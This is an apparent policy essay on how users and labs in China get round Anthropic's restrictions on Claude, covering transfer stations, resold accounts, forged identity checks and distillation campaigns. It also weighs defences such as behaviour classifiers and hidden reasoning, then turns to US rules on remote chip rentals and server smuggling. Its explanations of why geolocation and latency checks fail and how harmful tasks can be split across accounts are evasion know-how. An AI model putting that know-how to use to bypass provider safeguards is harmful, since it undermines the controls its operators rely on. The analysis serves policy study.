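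For two years a Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the business operates. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, even when they operate abroad. Like the American chip controls, the rule restricts customers based on their parent company but misses independent local firms with Chinese clients.

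In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identities this closely. Using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling access without authorisation can lead to a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), which describes the version of the policy in force since 12 November.

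OpenAI and Google do not officially offer their models in mainland China either. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) reports that people in China can generally open and keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Claude users who take the same precautions often lose their accounts without warning. Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-fraud organisation, describes black-market Telegram channels that sell Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude accounts.

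Large companies have gained access in other ways. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts that they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to people quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as another company that used such workarounds. These reports date from the summer of 2026, at least nine months after the ownership rule. Only that rule could have excluded the Singapore entity, because a geofence checks location and the entity really is in Singapore.

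### Transfer stations

The simplest option is to buy a ready-made account from a Chinese shopping site such as Taobao or Xianyu. Anthropic keeps closing these accounts, so they suit people who want Claude briefly or occasionally. Programmers and start-ups need something more reliable, and many of them use services known in China as transfer stations.

A transfer station is a server outside China that takes requests from a user's software, forwards them to Anthropic through its own Claude account, and returns the answers. The user pays the station in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and needs no foreign card or VPN. Qian found that customers include professors, students, hobbyists and companies. The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university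 district, six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. Chinese law forbids unregistered AI services, but Qian writes that small stations mostly go unpunished and that the government is reluctant to cut its developers off from American models.

Few people run the whole business. Some merchants collect accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and the station rotates through the accounts and balances the load among them. Some of the station's customers are resellers. If Anthropic bans a station's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

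Stations usually charge about 1 yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86 percent, and Qian reports some prices at a twentieth of Anthropic's. Part of the saving comes from free trial credit, discounts meant for universities and companies, and $200-a-month flat-rate subscriptions that the station splits among several people. Some accounts cost the operator nothing because somebody paid for them with a stolen card, but Qian could not establish how many.

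Some stations also charge for an expensive model but use a cheap one, which they can do because users cannot see which model answered. Researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute, audited 17 such services and found that this was widespread, according to Qian. On a medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent, while the real Gemini 2.5 scored about 84 percent.

The operator can keep a copy of everything that passes through, and several Chinese developers say the profit comes from these records. Records from a programming assistant contain long chains of reasoning, real code and corrections by human engineers, all useful for training another model. Qian could not verify how many operators sell the records or to whom.

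At these prices, a barred user of Claude can pay much less than a lawful one. This undercuts one of the main hopes for location controls, that they make evasion expensive. The drawbacks include interruptions, weaker models and strangers reading the user's code. A bank might well find those unacceptable, but a student probably wouldn't.

### Why a true location does not help

When a request arrives from a transfer station, Anthropic sees the station's internet address. A better geolocation database would not help, because the server that sent the request is actually in a permitted country.

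The delay test that exposes many residential proxies also fails against transfer stations, because it needs some answers to come from the customer's distant machine. A transfer station has to read each request to send it on under its own account, so the customer's encrypted session ends at the station. The station then opens a separate session to Anthropic and answers every message in it itself, so there is no difference in delay to measure.

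Anthropic also can't refuse all addresses that belong to data centres, as a website might do to keep out VPNs. Companies that build products on Claude run their software in data centres, and their traffic looks much like a transfer station's. Some lawful businesses, such as OpenRouter, even do the same technical job as a transfer station, accepting requests from many customers and forwarding them to several AI companies. They differ in having agreements with the model companies and in who their customers are, but Anthropic can't tell either from an internet address.

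Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. This may partly reflect Chinese users connecting through servers in Singapore, though a rich city with many programmers and regional headquarters would rank high anyway. As more direct evidence, she writes that she could still reach Claude from mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without triggering an identity check.

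### The distillation campaigns

AI companies routinely distil their own models, training a smaller, cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A competitor can also distil the stronger model, either by training its own model on good answers it has collected or by having the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic's terms do not allow competitors to use Claude this way, and a Chinese laboratory may not use Claude at all.

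In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. The details differ by company:

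- DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions.
- Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
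- MiniMax was still at work when Anthropic found it, and the timing fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours.

The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

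That mixture is a reason to treat the totals with care. The White House also warned in April 2026 of distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Qian argues that both warnings misread the market by treating the proxies as something the laboratories designed for extraction, when most of the customers are ordinary people who want a good programming assistant. Moving quickly to a new model is weak evidence of distillation, since any enthusiastic customer would do the same. A match with a named employee is much stronger evidence of who was asking, but it doesn't show what the company did with the answers. Anthropic infers that from the volume and repetitiveness of the prompts. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for chip export controls, and its post describes the evidence without reproducing the records.

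American agencies backed the accusation in September 2026, when a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. It also says that MiniMax used Claude for everyday programming, so not every exchange was distillation.

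Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out in August 2025 or later. It also counts Moonshot's use of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation. These objections weaken the claim that distillation explains Chinese progress much more than they weaken the claim that barred companies gained access, which is the one that matters for judging a location control.

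The largest campaign came after Anthropic's February announcement. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that by September Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic had evidently found the operation by early June but had not stopped it.

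The September figure involved only about 3,500 accounts. If that count covers the whole period, each account averaged about 43,000 exchanges, compared with fewer than 1,200 in the June letter and about 700 in the February campaigns. The periods overlap, and Anthropic may have counted differently each time. Still, the numbers suggest that a distiller with few accounts can run many exchanges through each one before it is closed.

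Some of the seven laboratories in Anthropic's September disclosures had bought transcripts of other people's Claude conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Hacker News. This supports what Chinese developers told Qian about the trade in records. A laboratory that buys transcripts never contacts Claude, so checks on Claude's users cannot block it.

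### Identity documents

Anthropic's identity check is stronger than a geofence because a reseller has to produce a person, or a convincing imitation of one, for each account Anthropic checks. According to Qian, criminals use AI to generate identity documents and imitate a live face, and recruiters travel to poorer countries to find people who will complete a check themselves. She cites a precedent in the black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises, where traders sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If a Claude identity cost about the same, it would add about 15 percent to the first month's price of a $200 subscription, and a reseller could spread that cost over several customers.

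The check probably works better against individuals in China, who have only their own identity documents. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, the co-founder of a Beijing start-up told Osawa that he lost access to Claude's programming tool in the week after Anthropic announced the policy, though he did not know whether the policy was the reason.

A passport is poor evidence of eligibility, though, because Anthropic's rule depends on where people are and who controls their company, not on nationality. A Chinese student in London is a lawful customer. EconoTimes found that users with Chinese passports reported contradictory results. One passed a review on 31 October and lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others kept theirs. Some of those who lost access may have been in China, in which case the decision was right. Anthropic had published no totals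 by then.

Anthropic has published totals for account bans of all kinds. Yuan reports that it closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 decisions, so about one appeal in nine or ten succeeded. If the same share of all bans had been mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many of the accounts must have belonged to spammers who just opened another. It is also likely to be above 42,000. These figures don't show how many bans concerned location. One user in China said he kept an account for more than a year, at first writing only in English for fear of discovery, then lost it because the system misclassified him as a child.

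People who never wanted Claude can also be harmed. Someone who sells a face scan for a few dollars cannot control who gets it next, and Qian warns that buyers could reuse it to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving that person to deal with the consequences.

### Payment links

A shared card can link accounts that otherwise look unrelated, as it did with DeepSeek's. Resellers can respond by using more cards, some of them stolen. Anthropic cannot see the yuan payment from a user in China to the station, which would show that the access is being resold there. WeChat and Alipay carry that payment, so they are in much the same position as Christina Chapman's bank in the laptop-farm case. But they are Chinese companies, and their government has little interest in helping to enforce an American company's ban.

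A card's country is limited evidence of where its user is. Yuan reports that Claude's payment page recently began to offer UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and China as a billing region. Anthropic may have had Chinese people abroad in mind, since they carry UnionPay cards too. Requiring a user's card, address and location to match would block many students, migrants and business travellers. Treating shared cards as suspicious would also flag families and small firms.

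### Behaviour

Anthropic can look at what an account does instead of where it is. It has built classifiers, programs that sort traffic into suspicious and ordinary, to find patterns of distillation. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, are hard to explain innocently, even though a single such request would be unremarkable. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price. Such monitoring would also catch a $200 plan shared among strangers.

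Using software to look for patterns across accounts is the most promising response to large campaigns, because a distiller has to send many requests, wherever they appear to come from. It is much less useful for finding ordinary customers of a transfer station, because a programmer in Shenzhen asks for the same things as one in Seattle, and neither stands out when the station mixes their requests. Qian adds that someone who divides a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through different accounts is also hard to notice. Among lawful users, the method mainly burdens those who resemble distillers, such as researchers who run thousands of similar test questions or a company that processes its archive overnight. It also takes some privacy from every user.

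Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the company can only count extraction that it detects. But the measure has an advantage over every location check, because a reseller cannot pass on reasoning that it never receives. The Business Times linked Z.AI's late release partly to better defences of this sort, which is some outside evidence that they hinder distillers. Lawful customers may also lose access to the reasoning, which they might want to inspect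 to find out why an answer is wrong.

The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. That would poison a competitor's training data, but the agencies report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such changes. A lawful customer suspected by mistake would have no such tests. Anthropic would be charging that customer full price for answers it had secretly made worse, much as dishonest transfer stations do with their customers.

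### Shared warnings

Resellers often sell several companies' models, and distillers automatically switch routes when blocked. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators, such as suspicious addresses and patterns of requests, with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Once one company has identified a suspicious payment card or server, another can recognise it sooner. The information goes out of date quickly if a reseller can replace its accounts within hours, so it is probably more useful for tracing organisations than for blocking individual accounts.

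When companies share indicators, a programmer whom one company wrongly flags could lose access to several companies' models at once and have to appeal to each company separately. The companies can limit this by treating a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for a ban.

### What stricter enforcement would cost Anthropic

Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure covers violations of every kind. Yuan thinks Chinese users clearly account for a good part of it, but nobody has published their share. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. Zhou's *The China Clause*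 (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in its stock-market filing that its compliance measures had not always been effective and that third parties had got around its controls. Anthropic has mixed incentives to look closely for evaders, because it earns money from them until it closes their accounts but also has strong reasons to stop competitors from copying its models.

Government pressure can outweigh that incentive. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could get hold of them. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide and restored them only after the department lifted the restrictions. The shutdown kept transfer stations from reselling the models, but it also cut off every lawful customer. People in China had already tried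 Fable 5 and posted their impressions in the few days before the shutdown. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, but they don't say whether it did so before or after the shutdown.

### Cloud resellers

Anthropic also sells Claude through large cloud companies, which may hold the customer's contract and payment details instead of Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure as one service that Chinese firms allegedly used. The networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in February also spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms, so closing one route moved the traffic to another.

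Anthropic could require these companies to apply its ownership rule, report customers who resell access and cut off those who refuse to say whom they serve. These terms would work well in the Ant case, because a cloud company can use public records to trace a Singapore subsidiary to a well-known group. They would help less with a small local company that has no Chinese owner and doesn't disclose its clients. Lawful firms would face more paperwork and slower approval, and those that serve other businesses might have to reveal their customer lists to a supplier that competes with them. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* objects that restrictions on models can fail to stop determined users while harming legitimate developers, although it also condemns the resellers' fraud. This vetting would be hardest on small developers, because large companies have lawyers to answer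 the questions, while a start-up may just choose a model that is available without them.

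## Chinese firms renting AI chips abroad and know-your-customer rules

A Chinese company that rents AI chips abroad can train and run its own model without an account with Anthropic or a licence to import hardware. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, for instance, while engineers in Beijing use them over the internet, so checking the chips' location would reveal nothing wrong.

American law long allowed Chinese firms to rent AI chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network does not count as an export, and reaffirmed that position in 2014. A company therefore needed a licence to ship an advanced chip to Shanghai, but not to let someone in Shanghai remotely use the same chip in Kuala Lumpur.

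### Rentals in Indonesia and Malaysia

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced a rental of AI chips by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Aivres, a server company in California, sold about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which installed them in a Jakarta data centre for INF Tech to use. Export lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement was legal as long as INF Tech did not use the chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

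Another Chinese company went to more trouble to hide. The Journal reported in June 2025 that its engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training a model on about 300 rented servers. The company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its sellers began to check end users more closely, the data centre asked it to sign through a Malaysian company instead. The new company had three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The chips and their location stayed the same, but the new contract made it much harder to tell who the customer was.

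Rented chips have also contributed to some of China's strongest models. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

### Chinese-owned companies in California

A company in the United States that buys the chips may be Chinese-owned. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 on two such Nvidia customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres.

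RiCloud is a data-centre company in San Jose whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the findings, *CBS Investigation*. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. A KYC check should make a supplier ask about a former whisky importer that is spending $120 million on computing, although companies do change their line of business and the lease does not reveal who will use the servers.

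Aivres, which supplied Indosat, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. The United States put the parent on a trade blacklist in March 2023 but did not list Aivres. Faisal cites a New York Times analysis of trade records, which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers containing Blackwell chips. The records show where the machines went, and most of their users could be lawful.

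The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026) points out. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic, and a domestic sale needs no export licence, whoever owns the buyer. The licensing rules apply once the buyer sends the chips abroad.

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to cover unlisted subsidiaries by extending its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended (BIS, 2025). Whether the rule could affect Aivres depends on how much of it Inspur owns.

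### What the earlier rules asked about customers

An imaginary customer helps show how the rules differ. Kestrel is a start-up registered in Singapore, with a small office and a local director. It is owned by a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which is owned by an AI developer in Hangzhou. Kestrel wants to use 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and does not mention its Chinese parent company.

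In January 2024, BIS proposed a know-your-customer rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The rule would have required them to identify their foreign customers and the people who ultimately own or control those customers, and to make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. He left in place the older order behind the identity checks.

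The proposal would have required Kestrel to disclose its owners, and prosecutors could have brought charges if it lied. It would not have barred Kestrel for being Chinese-owned. Kestrel could also have avoided the questions by renting from a Malaysian company with its own servers, because the requirement applied only to American providers and their resellers.

The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 instead made information about remote users part of the application to export the chips to China. The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. It must also show that the computing power it exports will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and that the chips will not go to military or weapons-related users. An independent American laboratory must test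 the chips before they are exported, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

The exporter must also list any intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If Kestrel planned to rent H200s from a licensed data centre, it would belong on the list because of its parent. BIS could then investigate Kestrel, though being listed would not automatically disqualify it. If its parent were hidden, the exporter would see only a Singaporean company and leave it off the list. The list also misses anyone who becomes a customer after the sale, unless BIS asks for updates.

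In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The requirement dates from November 2023 and applies even if the company itself is elsewhere. Holland & Knight explain that companies were unsure whether it still applied because the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, had moved it to a different part of the regulations, and BIS had then stopped enforcing that rule.

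A seller would therefore need a licence to ship 1,000 H100s to Kestrel, but the guidance would not stop Kestrel from renting the same chips from a Malaysian company, because the test depended on who received the hardware, which in this case was the Malaysian company.

Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* noted in early 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to close that gap, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS control remote access directly, removing the doubt created by the agency's 2009 advice. BIS would still have to write a test that could be applied to Kestrel, because the bill does not contain one.

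### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, leaves the old definition of an export mostly alone. It regulates the shipment of a chip according to who will later use it remotely. Four groups may need a licence:

- Companies that export chips, or move them between or within foreign countries, need one if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to or for a restricted company. The test of headquarters and ultimate parent in the May guidance decides which companies are restricted.
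- A data centre's owner or operator needs one if it starts providing such a service later with chips that it already has. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.
- Data centres that were already providing such a service have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.
- Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs one regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips there without one, provided that the exporter files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

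Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 750 of them reach the threshold. KIberblick also gives 750 H100s as the equivalent, or 330 of the newer B200s. By that measure, INF Tech's rental in Jakarta was about seven times the threshold. RiCloud's 300 servers would be at least as far above it if each holds eight chips, as such servers usually do.

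A company can still do serious work without exceeding the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. A company with 750 H100s could do that much computing in about five months. But V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

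A restricted company could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked, which means they share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to work out whether theirs are linked. Data centres run by unconnected companies probably wouldn't count as linked, so a customer could rent 700 chips from each. It could use them to train several smaller models, but training one large model would be difficult because the chips would need to exchange data constantly and quickly.

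Whether an exporter needs a licence for a rental outside the five named countries depends on what it knows. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a deliberate refusal to look. The rule also requires data centres and exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. An exporter that never asked who owned Kestrel would have a poor defence. Its defence would be much better if it had asked and received forged papers that it had no reason to doubt, although the chips would do the same work for Hangzhou in either case.

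If Kestrel rents its 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, BIS gets a chance to examine any new shipment, because chips going to Malaysia need a licence anyway. BIS would still have to notice that the data centre's future customers include a start-up with an undisclosed parent. A shipment to Japan, or to a Malaysian data centre run by an American company, could go ahead without a licence unless the exporter knew about the start-up's parent in Hangzhou.

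Even an honest licence application might succeed, because BIS reviews applications for these rentals case by case. A seller applying to ship H200s directly to Kestrel would face a stricter standard, the presumption of denial.

The rule also exempts recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than advanced AI models, but both can run on the same chips. An operator relying on the exemption would need a way to tell whether its customer had switched from recommending videos to training a chatbot.

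### Where the parent would show

Ownership records are the easiest place to look. Journalists could use them to identify Yuxing as RiCloud's parent because Yuxing is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and must publish what it owns. A provider searching for Kestrel in Singapore's company register would find a shareholder in the British Virgin Islands and would probably have to ask Kestrel who its ultimate owner is. The provider could refuse to rent chips to Kestrel without documents proving the answer. The developer in Hangzhou could then transfer Kestrel to a friendly Singaporean and keep using the chips under a private agreement. Kestrel would become an independent local firm with a Chinese client. The rule formally covers that arrangement, but ownership records cannot reveal it.

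"Headquartered" can also be hard to apply to a company that is hiding nothing. For example, a start-up might move its head office and registration from Beijing to Singapore but keep most of its engineers in Beijing. Anthropic's ownership rule has a numerical threshold, but it doesn't specify how to determine where an owner is headquartered either.

Payments are harder to explain away because large clusters are expensive. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, Kestrel's bill would be about $17.5 million a year. A start-up with five employees and no product would need outside funding to pay that, and a provider could ask for audited accounts or the names of its investors. A direct transfer from Hangzhou would reveal the parent, but a loan from an investment fund in a third country would look much like ordinary venture capital, and only the fund and its bank might know whose money it was.

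How a customer uses the chips reveals more about its purpose than about its owner. A cluster that runs at full power day and night for two months is probably training a model, whereas one that answers users' questions is usually busier when those users are awake. Log-ins or large uploads from China would suggest a Chinese owner, but Kestrel's engineers could connect through their Singapore office, and carrying hard drives in suitcases, as in the Malaysian case, avoids the upload. The finished model could also leave on a hard drive, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fit on a single one-terabyte drive. The H200 rule partly addresses this by requiring exporters to verify restrictions on transferring model weights out of the data centre.

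Combining the three kinds of evidence works better than relying on one. Kestrel can produce a local shareholder, a plausible investor and log-ins from Singapore, but it would also have to explain why a company of its size needs so much computing power and what it does with the results. The provider is in a much better position to ask these questions than Anthropic is with a $20 subscriber, because it has few customers this large and each signs a long contract.

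A reseller removes most of that advantage. Suppose a Malaysian company leases 5,000 chips from the data centre and rents 1,000 of them to Kestrel. The data centre's records then show a real local business with many clients, accounts that match its spending and varied work on its machines. The rule still applies to Kestrel's rental because it covers "direct or indirect access". But to find Kestrel, the data centre would have to get and check the reseller's customer list, or rely on the reseller's own checks.

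Providers may also break the rules themselves. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Faisal writes that the United States blacklisted Megaspeed in late November and that the Justice Department is investigating it. A KYC duty is of little use if the company responsible for it is working for the barred customer. Exporters would then have to vet the provider's clients themselves, and some neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) already face such demands from Nvidia.

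### Cost and objections

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the rule's compliance costs and enforcement capacity, among other things. The checks should be affordable for large customers. If a thorough investigation of Kestrel's ownership cost $10,000, it would add less than 0.1 percent to the first year's bill. The same investigation of a university group renting eight chips would add about 7 percent. Such small customers may still need checking, because the threshold appears to apply to the total computing power that a data centre provides to all restricted companies. An operator can be sure of staying below it only if it knows which of its customers, including small ones, are restricted.

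Delay could be a bigger burden than paperwork. In the five named countries, a hospital or local bank that wants its own AI servers now has to wait for its supplier to get a licence, even though nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. Faisal reports that Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries as the licensing rules took effect. The halt kept chips from lawful buyers as well as diverters. American cloud companies can still bring chips into these countries under the reporting exemption, which gives them an advantage over law-abiding local competitors.

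Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for a broad set of industries and advises companies to consider raising concerns before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The firm singles out the threshold and how linked data centres are added together. It also calls some of BIS's statements about whether past rentals were legal "contestable". An operator that bought its chips lawfully, and relied on BIS's advice that renting them out was not an export, has reason to object if BIS now suggests that it broke the law.

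BIS replies that the rule logically extends existing controls, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia that cannot receive the chips without a licence should not be able to rent large numbers of them nearby. This is a persuasive argument for controlling large rentals, but a weaker one for licensing every shipment to five countries, which BIS justifies by the risk of physical diversion.

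BIS also stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone other than BIS. Whether BIS has the staff to judge the applications matters more than who drafted the rule, especially if they must review thousands of ordinary shipments to Singapore and Malaysia along with the few that involve somebody like Kestrel.

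John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) as an important step towards keeping chips out of the wrong hands. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Singapore and Malaysia therefore have a reason to open company records that a private data centre could never obtain, and their help might do more to expose Kestrel than another questionnaire.

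### Early effects

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times reported that Moonshot feared waiting a year or more between major releases. According to KIberblick, that gap would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but was now aiming for the end of the year. Insiders thought the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

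These are forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes that it loses all its computing power abroad. Data centres that already served Chinese companies could continue until February 2027 while they applied for licences, so most of the rule's effect was still to come. Better defences against distillation had also delayed Z.AI. Still, companies that could easily replace their rented chips through a reseller would have little reason to expect six-month delays. They either doubt that they can hide clusters of thousands of chips for long or expect data-centre operators to be unwilling to take the risk.

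Data centre operators' caution may turn out to be the rule's main strength. BIS warns operators that continue without a licence of "future export restrictions", which would cut them off from new Nvidia chips. A neocloud that plans to be in business in five years has too much to lose to risk that for one client. The threat is weaker against a company set up for a single lease, because it doesn't need future chips and its client may have finished training by the time BIS restricts it.

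## The Super Micro case and the smuggling of AI servers

Smuggled servers, unlike chips that a Chinese company rents abroad, are no longer where the seller expects them to be, so the intermediary has to hide their absence from the manufacturer and from American officials. In a New York case, prosecutors say a buyer in Southeast Asia did this by displaying thousands of fake servers while the real ones went to China.

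### The alleged scheme

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers containing Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed the company's office in Taiwan. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

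The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Super Micro. Court papers call the buyer Company-1, and Asia Times (2026) places its warehouse in Thailand. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although nobody involved had a licence to export them there.

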